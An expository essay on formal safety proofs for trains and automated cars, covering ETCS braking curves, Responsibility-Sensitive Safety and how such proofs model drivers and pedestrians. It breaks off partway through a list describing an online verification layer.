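# Extending safety proofs from driving and other physical systems to systems that include people

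## What a safety proof says, and where people enter it

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a stated requirement in every case that a model of the system allows. Engineers apply it to chips, operating-system kernels, railway signalling and, more recently, self-driving cars. Unlike a test, which covers one case at a time, a proof covers every case in the model, even if there are infinitely many, but nothing outside it. For a machine that works among people, the model must therefore include some description of what those people may do, and no equations describe people as well as engineers' equations describe brakes.

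### A train that must stop in time

A verification needs a description of the machine and its surroundings (the world model), a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable (the safety specification), and a proof that every run of the model satisfies the specification. *European Train Control System* (Platzer and Quesel, 2009) works through an example small enough to follow by hand. The European Train Control System (ETCS) is the common European standard for supervising the speed and position of trains. In the most advanced form of ETCS, a trackside computer called the radio block controller grants each train a movement authority, a stretch of track that the train may use, and extends it by radio as the track ahead clears. The train must not run past the end of its authority.

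In the model the train has a position p and a speed v, and its authority ends at e. Full brakes slow the train by b metres per second every second, and full power speeds it up by A. An on-board computer sets the acceleration, and up to ε seconds may pass before a new decision takes effect. Since a train at speed v needs v²/2b metres to stop, it can still respect its authority exactly when

v² ≤ 2b(e − p).

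Because of the delay, a computer that waits for this limit brakes too late. In the worst case the train runs at full power throughout the delay. It covers εv + Aε²/2 metres before the brakes act, and the speed it has gained adds A/b times that same distance to the braking. So the computer must start braking when the distance left falls to

S = v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv).

For a train at 40 metres per second (144 km/h), with b = 1, A = 0.5 and ε = 1, S is about 860 metres, of which about 60 are due to the delay.

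Platzer and Quesel prove safety by induction. The inequality holds at the start, and every step the model allows keeps it true. If the train is within S of the end, the protection system applies full brakes, and braking lowers both sides of the inequality at the same rate. If the train is further away, even full power for ε seconds leaves room to stop. The radio block controller may change the authority only to a new end that the train can still respect. Platzer and Quesel's theorem prover, KeYmaera, completed the safety proof in 153 steps and about 250 seconds without human guidance. Their first model, written straight from the informal ETCS specification, allowed collisions because that specification lacked the constraints on S and on new authorities.

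### The form of the result

Symbolaris' *Case Study*, a web page on the same line of research, gives the simplest version of the theorem: v² ≤ 2b(m − z) → [train] z ≤ m. Here z is the train's position, m is the end of its authority, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run of". The inequality to the left of the arrow is an assumption, and the model inside the brackets contains others, including that the brakes deliver b, the computer reacts within ε, and the measured speed is the real speed. Such a result is a conditional guarantee, a proved safety claim that holds only while its listed assumptions hold. If ice halves the braking force, the train overruns even though the theorem is still true.

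*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) gives a formula by which a guarantee holds for the real system if it holds for the model and the assumptions hold for the model and the real system taken together. The paper collects 423 assumptions from 104 papers on computer-controlled physical systems and excludes any that no observation could refute, such as "the environment behaves reasonably". The obvious assumption about people, that they "behave reasonably", fails the same test. The paper's scheme has a separate category for human behaviour, but its survey leaves out research on the interaction between people and such systems.

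An assumption can be useful without being exact. Platzer and Quesel let the speed controller pick any acceleration between −b and A, without specifying how it picks. This is called nondeterminism. The model contains a set of possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities, and the proof must cover all of these behaviours. A person operating the throttle would fit the same description, so the proof would cover that person too, without a model of their psychology.

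A model is a sound overapproximation if it includes every behaviour that can really occur, and possibly some that cannot. Soundness has to be checked. Platzer and Quesel proved it for one realistic speed controller by showing that the looser model can bring the train to any place the controller can, at the same time. They also allowed for wind, friction and other disturbances by letting the real deceleration fall short of b by up to some amount u. With u = 0.1 in the example above, the distance S grows from about 860 to about 956 metres. A wider model therefore reduces performance, and if u reaches b, no distance is safe. A model that is too narrow is worse, because the proof still succeeds but does not apply to the real train.

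Large systems also need assume-guarantee reasoning, in which engineers prove each part safe on the assumption that the others keep to their stated behaviour. Instead of modelling every train in Europe together, Platzer and Quesel proved that trains can never collide if each stays within its own authority and the authorities never overlap. They then verified a single train dealing with its radio block controller. The train's proof relies on the controller to issue only feasible authorities, and the controller relies on each train to report its rear position correctly so that it can keep authorities apart. A person can also be one of the parts. *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2025) applies the method to a pilot and an aircraft system as one team, with the caveat that designers should reconsider a requirement if they change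 their assumptions about the pilot.

Some of a proof's assumptions can be checked while the machine runs. A runtime monitor checks them and triggers a fallback, such as full braking, when they do not hold. Monitors derived from a verified model with the ModelPlex method test whether any run of the model leads from one measurement to the next. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study on driving rules, explains that if one does, the proof also covers the new state. If none does, the measured behavior does not fit the model. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) finds that recovery in the model depends on the fallback starting as soon as the violation begins. That may be difficult with people, because a monitor can detect that a pedestrian has moved faster than the model allows only after she has done it.

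### Road users, operators and recipients

A road user is a person outside the machine who shares its space, such as another driver or a pedestrian. The train proof involves almost no road users, because movement authorities keep other traffic away and Platzer and Quesel treat crossing gates as a separate, easier matter. Roads have no movement authorities, so a proof for a car must assume limits on how others accelerate, brake and swerve, or assume that they follow certain rules. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical driving rules that researchers at Mobileye published in 2017, takes the second approach. The proof cannot leave other people's behaviour entirely nondeterministic, because a pedestrian who may do anything physically possible may step out one metre in front of the bumper, and only a parked car could then satisfy the specification.

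An operator controls, supervises or takes over from the machine. What the proof must assume about operators depends on the design, and ETCS contains both extremes. The European Railway Agency's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020) describes how the on-board computer calculates, several times a second, the point beyond which it will "bypass the human in charge" and brake. Before that point the driver gets an indication, a permitted speed and a warning, at distances that allow for fixed driver reaction times. If the driver reacts more slowly than that, the train brakes automatically and does not overrun. *A Framework for Hybrid Systems with Denial-of-Service Security Attack* (2014) models a train that similarly falls back on controlling itself if neither the driver nor another controller answers within a time limit. In both designs, the safety argument holds even if the driver does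 not respond.

The other extreme is an ETCS train slowly approaching a closed signal at what the standard calls release speed. Signal+Draht (2012), a railway signalling journal, reports that under version 2.3.0 of the specification the driver is then responsible for stopping. The driver may misjudge where the signal stands or misread the display, and the emergency brake acts only once the train's antenna has passed the track equipment at the signal. A proof that no train passes a closed signal would have to assume, for this last stretch, that the driver looks, understands and brakes in time. A proof for a partly automated car would have to assume the same of the person supervising it, for the whole journey.

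A recipient is someone who receives a system's output and decides what to do with it, such as a doctor given a suggested diagnosis or a person who has asked a chatbot a chemistry question. Any harm comes later, through the recipient's decision. Either the proof must assume something about what recipients will do with each possible output, or the specification must cover only the outputs and class some as unacceptable however they are used. The train example needs neither, because its specification is about positions and speeds.

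### Why a brake is easier to bound than a driver

Even the bound on braking, b, is a statistical claim, though the proof treats this "guaranteed" deceleration as certain. The European Railway Agency's method starts from the deceleration that a train achieves under fixed reference conditions and multiplies it by correction factors. One factor covers the spread of performance on dry rails. Engineers can calculate this factor by simulating many random combinations of component performance, and it comes with a confidence level, the probability that a given emergency stop will be at least that strong. The agency says wet rails remain extremely difficult to model, so the factor for them comes from field tests. Still, the number comes from an agreed procedure. iTeh's *Railway applications* (2025), the catalogue entry for the European standard EN 17997 on these braking parameters, lists safety assessors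 among the standard's users, so checking the number is part of an assessor's job.

A bound on people's behaviour would therefore not be disqualified merely for being statistical. It could state that 99.9 per cent of drivers respond within a given number of seconds, but that figure would be hard to defend. Brake pads perform the same with or without automation, but drivers may pay less attention when a computer is ready to help, so a figure measured without the automation may not hold with it. Engineers can list the conditions that matter to a brake: wear, temperature, slope and water. A list for attention would include boredom, phone use, last night's sleep and what the driver believes about the machine. A sensor can measure deceleration directly, but a camera that tracks a driver's eyes records where they point, not what the driver has understood.

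Judgement is harder still, because it has no obvious unit. A designer can measure a late reaction in seconds and add distance to make up for it. No similar quantity exists for a driver who sees the hazard and turns the wrong way, or for a reader who puts a correct answer to bad use. Assuming the worst case doesn't help much either. A train assumed to have the worst plausible brakes can still run a service if it keeps a somewhat larger distance. The worst case for an operator is no response at all, and a designer can allow for that only by building a machine that does not need the operator. For a recipient, it is the most harmful use that anyone could make of the output.

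### The question, and what could answer it

In *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, David Manheim (2024) used driving to answer critics who hold that proofs are of no practical use in the physical world, or for a system embedded in "messy human systems". Guaranteed safe AI is the proposal to give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees by means of a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. Manheim said he was not arguing that it solves AI safety generally, only that it works in one domain where people are everywhere. In the comments, the machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich objected that nobody can prove safety in an open world, where things happen that no model included. Manheim agreed in general but denied that the objection applied to his narrow case. Dietterich also suggested the name "provable safety modulo assumptions", with progress measured by how far researchers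 can shrink the assumptions, and Manheim changed the title of his post accordingly.

That standard suits systems that include people, because one can ask what a proof assumes about road users, operators or recipients, whether the assumption is true, and what happens when it is false. No single kind of evidence answers all three questions. A proof establishes what follows from its assumptions, but not whether real people satisfy them. Computer checks of operator models can cover every combination of the human errors that the modeller has included, and so reveal dangerous sequences that no designer had imagined, but they cannot show the effects of errors the modeller left out.

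The assumptions have to be checked by observation. Experiments can measure how quickly people respond, or how often they fail to, under controlled conditions, but the participants usually know that someone is watching, and a simulator cannot hurt them. Records of deployed systems come from real streets, where people can be hurt, and can show how often things go wrong over many miles. However, these records depend on what the systems' operators choose or have to report, and a low crash rate does not by itself show whether the proof's assumptions held or the system was lucky. An accident investigation can reconstruct in detail how one assumption about one person failed, which shows that the failure is possible but gives little evidence of how often it happens.

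Most of the material on general-purpose AI is argument, either proposing what the model and the specification should contain or objecting that nobody can write them. These arguments can expose a missing step or a hidden assumption about people, but they cannot supply a measured value corresponding to b in the train proof.

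## Proofs for driving and what they assume about other drivers

A driving proof assumes limits on how other road users behave, and RSS justifies those limits by drawing on the law. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) starts from the duty of care, the principle in civil law that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. A careful driver allows for what others can reasonably be expected to do. RSS defines "reasonable" numerically and works out what follows from those numbers.

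### Why RSS does not promise zero accidents

An action is absolutely safe, in the paper's terms, if no accident can follow from it at any later time. Cars in traffic can't meet this standard. If a car is in the middle lane of a motorway with other cars ahead, behind and on both sides, it can't avoid a collision when one of them swerves into it. A car could avoid such positions only by not driving, because they occur on every road with more than two lanes. RSS therefore sets a weaker requirement, that the car should never be responsible for an accident and should compensate for other people's reasonable mistakes where it can.

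Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also reject the usual alternative to proof, which is to drive many miles and count the crashes. They put the human rate at one death per million hours of driving and think society will want machines to be a thousand times safer. To show a rate of one death per billion hours, a company would need to drive for about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles, and start again whenever it changed the driving software. Even that would be weak evidence, because they prove that a car that has an accident once in N hours on average has at least a 13 per cent chance of driving N hours without one (for rare accidents the exact figure is about 37 per cent). Simulation does not solve this problem either, because a simulator that accurately predicts how people react to one version of the software may still fail to predict how they would react to an odd manoeuvre by the next.

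RSS begins with five rules in plain language:

1. Do not hit anyone from behind.
2. Do not move recklessly into another driver's lane.
3. Treat right of way as something "given, not taken".
4. Take extra care where you cannot see far.
5. Prevent any accident that you can prevent without causing a different one.

The mathematical version of the law has to match how people understand it, and it has to allow a car to drive without blocking traffic. A car that changed lanes only when nobody else needed to adjust would be too cautious to be useful. It must also be possible to prove that a car complies, which excludes any rule under which a harmless-looking move could put the car at fault for an accident much later.

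### The following distance

The simplest case has one lane and two cars going the same way, neither of which ever reverses. The rear car travels at speed v_r and the front car at v_f. The front driver may brake at any moment, at up to b_max. The rear car takes time ρ to respond, and in the worst case it spends that time accelerating at rate a. It then brakes at b_min or harder until it stops.

During the response time the rear car covers v_r·ρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + aρ. Braking from that speed takes a further (v_r + aρ)²/(2·b_min). The front car, meanwhile, needs v_f²/(2·b_max) to stop. The gap at the start must be at least the difference:

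d = v_r·ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max),

or zero if this comes out negative.

The formula compares only the places where the two cars stop, so it would be wrong if they could touch earlier. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, shows case by case that they cannot. He assumes b_min is smaller than b_max, so the front car always loses speed faster. Once the rear car is moving faster than the front car, it continues to do so until it stops, so the gap is smallest either at the start or at the end.

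The first three terms are the same as the distance S at which the train in the ETCS example must start braking, with ρ in place of ε and the terms in a different order. The last term is new. It subtracts the distance that the front car will travel while stopping, and it is the only term that involves another driver.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car needs 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 = 65.4 metres to stop and the front car needs 25, so the safe distance is 40.4 metres. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead, it stops in 20 metres and the rear car would need a gap of 45.4 metres, so the proof no longer applies at 40.4. In the worst case, the rear car hits the stationary car at about 6 m/s. In practice it may well avoid a collision, because if it holds its speed during the response time instead of accelerating, it stops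 with about 40 centimetres to spare. The theorem does not guarantee that margin, which exists because the other assumptions are pessimistic.

A larger b_max is a safer assumption about the front driver but requires a longer gap. If b_max is infinite, the rear car must treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, which requires a gap of 65.4 metres in the example. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that traffic could not flow normally at such distances, and they want regulators to set the values. b_max would then describe what a driver is entitled to assume about someone else's braking, whereas the b in the train proof describes what the brakes can do.

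This particular assumption about people need not be weak, though. Tyre grip limits an ordinary car's braking to about 10 m/s² on a dry road, whatever its driver wants, and assuming this physical limit adds only five metres to the required gap in the example. The limit doesn't hold if the front car stops by hitting something.

Response time has no such limit. If a person who needs 1.5 seconds to respond drives the following car and nothing else changes, the safe distance rises to 73.4 metres. At 40.4 metres, that driver could hit the stopped car at about 16 m/s (58 km/h). The paper allows different parameters for human drivers, but it also remarks that people driving at 30 m/s on a motorway commonly follow at much less than 45 metres. At that speed, the formula gives exactly 45 metres for a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond, doesn't accelerate in that time, and then brakes exactly as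 hard as the car in front. Anyone who responds that slowly and follows more closely breaks the first rule, unless they can brake harder than the car ahead.

### Proper response and the induction

A situation is dangerous when the gap is smaller than d. From the moment it becomes dangerous, the rear car must make a proper response. For the first ρ seconds it may do anything except accelerate harder than a. After that it must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. If it is standing still in a dangerous situation, it must not set off. The front car must not brake harder than b_max.

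The proof that this prevents collisions is by induction over time, starting from any moment at which the situation is safe. If it stays safe forever, there is no collision, since two cars cannot touch without first being too close. Otherwise, there is a first moment at which it becomes dangerous. The gap is then exactly d, which is chosen to be just enough for the proper response to end without contact. The response ends either with the gap safe again or with the rear car at rest, and a car at rest waits until the gap is safe before it moves. Either way, the situation becomes safe again, and the same argument applies from that moment.

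This gives two guarantees. First, a car that responds properly will not hit the car in front, provided that the car in front stays within b_max and does not reverse. Second, if every road user responds properly, there are no collisions at all, a result that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call "utopia". The second guarantee assumes more about other drivers, because it requires all of them to comply, including those who tend to follow too closely. Neither guarantee rules out a tailgater hitting a properly driven car from behind.

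On a road with several lanes, RSS adds a safe sideways distance, which must leave some space between two cars even if each drifts towards the other for its response time and then stops drifting. Cars collide only if they are too close both lengthways and sideways, so a situation counts as dangerous only when both distances are unsafe. The distance that became unsafe last determines which car must respond and how. Cars driving side by side are already too close lengthways, so a sideways movement creates the danger, and the cars must stop drifting. Cars in the same lane are already too close sideways, so the one behind must brake when the distance lengthways becomes unsafe. A driver who squeezes into a ten-metre gap has therefore created the danger, and the car behind has broken no rule.

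Under rule 5, that car must still brake or steer away if it can do so without breaking its duties to anyone else. To plan the manoeuvre, it predicts that the other driver will keep doing what he is doing now. The rest of RSS allows for a worst case, but this prediction covers only one likely future, so the manoeuvre may fail if the driver changes his mind halfway.

The rules apply to pairs of cars. A car works out its proper response to each neighbour separately. Each response limits the car's acceleration, and the car obeys the strictest limit. The paper explains that if a car also had to speed up whenever someone approached fast from behind, this could conflict with its duty to brake for the car in front. The proofs would then have to consider all the traffic at once.

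Proofs that cover junctions need a definition of priority. A driver with a green light has priority, but must still stop for a car stuck in the junction if he can. The RSS rule that right of way is "given, not taken" covers this case. When a car edges out past a building, a vehicle hidden behind the building could be approaching at enormous speed, so RSS assumes that hidden vehicles keep to a speed limit that depends on the place.

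A car may also assume that the car it follows is responding properly to whatever is further ahead. In one example from the paper, a car follows another at a safe distance, and the leader swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle. The follower, with traffic alongside, may be unable to avoid a crash. It is not at fault, because it was entitled to assume that the leader would brake. The stationary vehicle did nothing, and the leader, which broke the rules, drove away undamaged. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that such an accident may have no clearly responsible party. The "utopia" theorem still holds, because if everyone had followed the rules, the leader would have braked.

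### Separating the theorem from the assumption

Later work made the logical structure more explicit. Hasuo, a computer scientist at Japan's National Institute of Informatics, defines an RSS rule as a condition paired with a proper response. The car must be able to check the condition, such as "the gap exceeds d", from current positions and speeds. He requires that whenever the condition holds, carrying out the response leads to no collision, and that the car itself respects the five plain-language rules while carrying it out.

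This is assume-guarantee reasoning of the kind that Platzer and Quesel used for trains. Each car's safety proof assumes that the other cars follow the rules, and its responsibility proof shows that it follows them too. For the following distance, Hasuo proves safety as a theorem but can argue for responsibility only informally, because nobody has defined the five rules mathematically. A human driver has neither proof. Hasuo accepts this and calls it unrealistic to expect RSS to eliminate accidents, since human drivers in particular may not follow the rules.

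He also makes a comparison that shows how much the proof depends on its assumptions. His model leaves out the possibility that a comet hits the front car and stops it instantly. The following driver would not be at fault for the resulting crash, and he observes that the same reasoning applies when another driver cuts in recklessly. He is logically right, because the proof covers neither event. But a designer can ignore comets because they almost never hit cars, and reckless cut-ins are not that rare.

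In *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving*, Haydon, Bondu, Hasuo and colleagues (2023) divide the safety argument into a lemma and an assumption. The conditional safety lemma says that there is no collision if all vehicles comply with the RSS rules. The rule compliance assumption says that all vehicles do comply. Their proof covers only the lemma. They defend the assumption by arguing that RSS rules are simple enough to write into contracts and standards, and that a car's safety system can enforce them. For pedestrians, they have in mind very mild rules, such as not jumping onto a motorway, which law and custom enforce. This defence works best for automated cars, because their software can prevent them from breaking a rule, whereas law and custom only discourage people from breaking one.

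The paper's main result covers a harder case than following another car. An automated car in Japan, where people drive on the left, turns right across oncoming traffic while both directions have a green light. Its proper response is to stop as fast as it can, and the task is to find the starting positions and speeds from which that is safe. Haydon and colleagues describe each car with three small diagrams, for its position, speed and reaction timer. Their program then works backwards from the forbidden states, in which both cars occupy the area where their paths cross, and derives the condition for a safe start in a couple of minutes.

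In this model the oncoming driver may accelerate, cruise or brake, and the proof covers everything between the fastest and the slowest behaviour. But once the automated car enters the crossing area, the model requires the oncoming driver to see it and, after a response time, brake as hard as possible. The model also assumes that both cars keep to their lanes, which Haydon and colleagues say one can confirm because neither car is signalling.

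They tested the derived condition on 2,916 combinations of starting positions and speeds, each with eight behaviours of the oncoming car, for a total of 23,328 simulations. Of the 2,296 combinations that met the condition, none led to a collision. Of the 620 that did not, 558 led to one in at least one simulation, so the condition was too strict in only 62 cases. But the simulated oncoming cars all braked as assumed in the model, so the test checks the derivation and shows that the condition is rarely too strict, but cannot show whether drivers behave like the model. Both cars had a response time of 0.3 seconds. A driver at 15 m/s who needs 1.5 seconds travels 18 metres further before braking, and one who is looking at a phone may not brake at all.

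Such proofs also apply only to the scene they were worked out for. Haydon and colleagues cite tests in which a simulated car behaved dangerously at an intersection, although an RSS software library was supposed to safeguard it. They say this happened because the library essentially applied the rule for following another car.

*Algorithmic Ethics* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2021) analyses the five rules as obligations. Most verification uses logics of necessity, in which anything that is necessarily true is true. But people and machines sometimes fail to do what they ought, so the paper uses a deontic logic, a logic of obligation and permission. In this logic, time branches into many possible futures, each with a value, and an action narrows the set of possible futures. An agent ought to bring something about if all of its best actions guarantee it. An action is among the best unless some other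 action would be better no matter what everyone else does.

Writing the rules in this logic requires choices that their plain wording hides. "Do not hit anyone from behind" could mean that the car must guarantee that no such collision happens, or that it must not deliberately bring one about. Under the first reading, the car would be violating its obligation most of the time, because other drivers are free to act and hardly any action can guarantee this for long. The second reading permits any of the car's best actions that leaves a chance of avoiding a collision. Rule 3 also has to be worded carefully. If a car may proceed only when everyone else gives way, and it skids on a wet road and cannot help proceeding, the logic implies that it has a duty to make everyone else give way. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas rewrite the rule to avoid this. They also add a group obligation to let somebody go, since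 a rule that only forbids taking the right of way would allow traffic to stand still for ever. They leave out Rules 4 and 5 as too vague to formalise. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define both, but their definitions rely on equations of motion, which Shea-Blymyer and Abbas set out to avoid.

They object most sharply to the pairwise design. A driver who brakes repeatedly for no reason may cause the car behind to do the same, until a third car runs into the second. Under RSS, the first driver has no duty to prevent an accident between two others. In the logic, not refraining from an act one could refrain from is equivalent to doing it, so they conclude that RSS permits a car to facilitate accidents between other people. The objection matters only where somebody breaks the rules, because if the second and third cars both kept their distance d, no amount of braking within b_max would make them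 collide. But some people do follow too closely in real traffic, and there a car can meet every RSS duty to its neighbours and still set off a crash for which someone else is to blame under RSS.

### Proofs around a learned driver

These proofs cover rules for acceleration, braking and steering, but the software that drives a modern automated car is largely a neural network. The network has learned from examples or by trial and error, and nobody can verify it line by line. In his post, Manheim proposed leaving the network unverified and putting a simple, verified program between it and the controls. *Safe AI for CPS*, a 2018 review by Fulton and Platzer, describes a worked-out version of this for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards.

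The method uses ModelPlex to derive two runtime monitors from a proof about the car and its surroundings. The first checks whether the last movement fit the model, and the second checks whether the proof covers a proposed action. As long as the first check passes, the learner may choose only actions that pass the second. The resulting theorem is that if the model's equations of motion are accurate, the car never enters an unsafe state, no matter what the learner has learned or how badly. For a limit on following distance, the verified program only has to cap the acceleration.

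In the review's own example, a car moves in a straight line towards a stationary obstacle, and a disturbance within known bounds alters the car's acceleration. Fulton and Platzer insist that the proof cover every possible value of the disturbance. They argue that ignoring one with a probability of 5 per cent would be unsafe, because it may well occur at some point on a long drive. By that standard, an RSS proof would have to cover the rare driver who brakes harder than b_max, not just the drivers a regulator considers reasonable.

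When the observed movement does not fit the model, their basic algorithm allows the learner any action, since the actions proved safe in the model are no longer known to be safe. A refinement rewards the learner for reducing the mismatch, and in experiments the learner soon returned to conditions that the model covers. That return is not guaranteed unless the deviations have a known limit. If the mismatch comes from a person doing something unexpected, the safety guarantee is lost when that person is most likely to be in danger.

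Fulton and Platzer's review also covers an extension that keeps several models at once and enforces the safe limits of every model that observation has not yet ruled out. In traffic, the models might include an attentive driver and a distracted one. The car would have to be safe with both until the other driver's behaviour ruled one out. The proof would still not cover a driver who matched neither model.

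Modelling errors can also lead to a proof that a faulty design is safe. In an extreme case, a following car without brakes passes verification because the model assumes that the car in front never slows down. *Safety Proofs for Automated Driving using Formal Methods* (Selvaraj, 2022) develops guidelines and methods for finding subtle errors of this kind.

### Having an accident and causing one

Manheim originally wrote in his post that, if other cars obey the law, cars that follow RSS will only have accidents if their sensors are wrong. In the comments, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, called this an obvious falsehood. He said that roads may be more slippery than the car estimates, that the car may misread the layout of the road, and that the rules do not mention pedestrians. In his view, RSS proves that no accidents happen in an extremely simplified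 "toy world", and the whole question is whether that result carries over to real roads.

Manheim replied that he had meant accidents the car causes, and changed "have" to "cause" in the post. He also added exceptions for pedestrians who jump out in front of the car, other illegal acts and acts of God. He pointed out that the 2017 paper discusses pedestrians. Habryka granted this but called the treatment "extremely cursory", and said it amounts to assuming that pedestrians follow RSS too.

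The paper's short section on pedestrians applies the same kind of rules to them as to cars, with different parameters, and priority depends on the type of road. On a residential street, pedestrians have priority. A person standing there might set off in any direction, so the paper draws a circle around her, and a car must always be able to stop or pass without entering it. With a response time of half a second and an acceleration and deceleration of 2 m/s², the circle has a radius of 50 centimetres. That is how far she would get if she started walking, noticed the car and stopped again. The calculation therefore assumes that the pedestrian responds properly, as Habryka said. Manheim described pedestrians standing in the road as largely unpredictable in the paper's model, which is true of the direction in which they set off, but the model assumes that they will stop.

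This assumption matters at ordinary speeds. If a car steers straight and passes her with a metre to spare, it stays outside the circle and the condition sets no limit on its speed. If she does not notice the car and keeps accelerating at 2 m/s², she covers that metre in one second, while a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres. Habryka suspected that RSS could permit reckless driving near pedestrians if its assumptions about them were wrong, and the condition as the paper states it is evidence for his view. It is unclear whether the car would be to blame under RSS. The pedestrian has priority on such a street, but in another of the paper's examples, a runner who could have stopped but did not is responsible.

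That example also contains a figure that does not follow from its premises. A pedestrian runs at 10 km/h, and according to the paper, cars should not enter her path less than roughly 15 metres ahead of her. The formula gives about 5 metres with the paper's stated parameters. The discrepancy does not affect the theorems, which hold for any parameters, but it changes who is to blame when a car crosses ten metres in front of a runner.

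When a pedestrian at a crossing has a red light, the car may drive at normal speed on the assumption that she will stay on the pavement. If she steps out while the car can still stop, it must stop. If she steps out too late for it to stop and it hits her, it is not responsible.

Habryka was right about the wording, because the paper's claim of a world without collisions depends on all road users complying, including pedestrians, and Manheim's original sentence mentioned only cars. Habryka was wrong that the paper leaves out pedestrians, and his point about slippery roads is weaker than it looks, because the paper lets the parameters vary with the road surface. Manheim could also fairly reply that engineers already estimate failure rates for such things, as railway engineers do for brakes. Manheim was also right that safety cannot mean that nobody is ever harmed near the machine. He argued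 that the only safe AI by that standard would be a "universal dictator" with enough power to control every outcome.

But "cause" is a stronger word than the paper's proof supports. The paper defines a road user as responsible for an accident if they failed to make the proper response, so a car that always makes it is blameless by definition, without any theorem. The proof adds that, when nothing is hidden from view, two road users who both comply cannot collide, so at least one party to every collision has broken a rule. That is useful for courts and insurers, but a complying car can still help cause an accident in the everyday sense, as the examples of the swerving leader and the chain of braking cars show. Manheim also told another commenter that the guarantee of not being at fault does not generally require rule 5. The "utopia" proof can do without that rule, but the paper makes an available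 evasive manoeuvre part of the proper response, so a car that could have swerved safely and did not is at fault.

The two readings differ most over a child hidden behind a parked car. The 2017 paper includes this among its examples of limited visibility and lets the car assume that the hidden pedestrian will not come out in front of it. Under this assumption, if a child does come out and is hit, the car is not to blame. RSS also allows a different result, because the maximum speed it assumes for a hidden person is a parameter that can vary by place. A higher maximum outside a school would force cars to slow down there, but the paper gives no value for the parameter. A commenter on Manheim's post noted that Mobileye's website, under rule 4, describes people driving with extra caution in a school drop-off zone because children act unpredictably.

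## Ways of modelling road users in a proof

Whether a car must slow down for a child it cannot see depends on which movements of other people the proof has to cover. There are four main ways to model these movements. A proof can cover every physically possible movement, or only those that are lawful or reasonably foreseeable. It can also use a probability distribution learned from data, or treat the other person as a player in a game who reacts to the car.

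| Model of the road user | What the proof guarantees | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Every physically possible motion | No collision, whatever anyone does within physical limits | The car often has no provably safe move except to stop |
| Every lawful or reasonably foreseeable motion | No collision unless someone breaks an assumed rule or limit | Someone breaks one |
| A probability distribution learned from data | A collision risk below a chosen threshold, if the distribution is right | The distribution is wrong, or small risks add up |
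| A player who reacts to the car | No collision if the other person chooses as the model predicts | The person does not see the car, or wants something the model left out |

### Every possible motion and the freezing robot

A reachable set contains every position a road user could occupy at a given time, based on their current position and speed and a limit on their acceleration. Calculating it requires no theory of what the person wants. If the car's possible positions never overlap with the set, the car and the road user cannot collide. But reachable sets grow quickly. With a limit of 8 m/s², another car could be anywhere within 4 metres of its expected position after one second, and anywhere within 36 metres after three. Pek, Koschi and Althoff point out in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* that the unsafe area may eventually block the whole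 road.

This caution can make a car wait for a pedestrian who is only standing at the kerb. If the car takes 0.5 seconds to respond and then brakes at 6 m/s², it needs 0.5v + v²/12 metres to stop from speed v, which is 13.3 metres at 10 m/s (36 km/h). If it must always be able to stop before the line along which she might cross, it can travel at no more than 5.3 m/s when the line is 5 metres ahead, and no more than 1.6 m/s at one metre. Its permitted speed falls to zero as it reaches the line, and it waits there until she leaves.

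The car can avoid this only by getting past before she could reach its path. From the last point at which it could still stop, a car 4.5 metres long travelling at a constant v m/s needs 0.5 + v/12 + 4.5/v seconds to clear her line. The shortest such time is 1.7 seconds, at about 7.3 m/s. In that time, a pedestrian who accelerates from rest at 2 m/s², up to a top speed of 2 m/s, covers about 2.4 metres. So no constant speed is provably safe for passing someone who stands closer to the car's path than that, and on many streets people stand much closer.

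In a crowd, people could step into any path a robot might take, so a robot that insists on a provably safe path stops, even though people would have let it through. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. Stopping would not help either in the most extreme case, where every other vehicle is trying to hit the car. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022), a survey, observes that in dense traffic this would cause a collision every few seconds.

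Hidden areas make the problem worse. According to *Don't double it* (2026), early planners assumed that an infinitely long vehicle might come out of any hidden area at maximum speed. This assumption could cause deadlock in dense traffic and even create danger, because other drivers find a car that plans this way hard to predict. A cyclist passing parked cars also allows for a door opening, but usually by slowing down a little.

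How often a car freezes depends heavily on the assumed limit on a pedestrian's acceleration. If the limit is 1 m/s², she covers at most 1.5 metres in those 1.7 seconds, and if it is 0.6 m/s², at most 0.9 metres. Lowering the limit lets the car pass people standing closer to its path, but a real pedestrian may still step out faster than the proof assumes.

### Lawful motion, checked as the car drives

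The usual remedy is to leave out movements that the law forbids. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020) defines legal safety as never causing an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. RSS has a similar aim, but it derives a rule for each type of situation in advance, whereas the Munich group behind the 2020 paper verifies each planned movement while the car drives. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) describes a trial of an earlier version on a test car at Carnegie Mellon University.

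Pek and colleagues' framework has the same layout as Manheim's proposal, with a safety layer between unverified planning software and the controls. The layer repeats four steps:

1. For each road user that the sensors detect, it computes every position that the person could lawfully occupy over the next few seconds.
2. It takes the first part of the path that the planner proposes and attaches a fallback manoeuvre, such as braking to a standstill or moving onto the hard shoulder.
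3. It computes every position that the car itself might occupy along this combined path, allowing for sensor noise and imperfect control.
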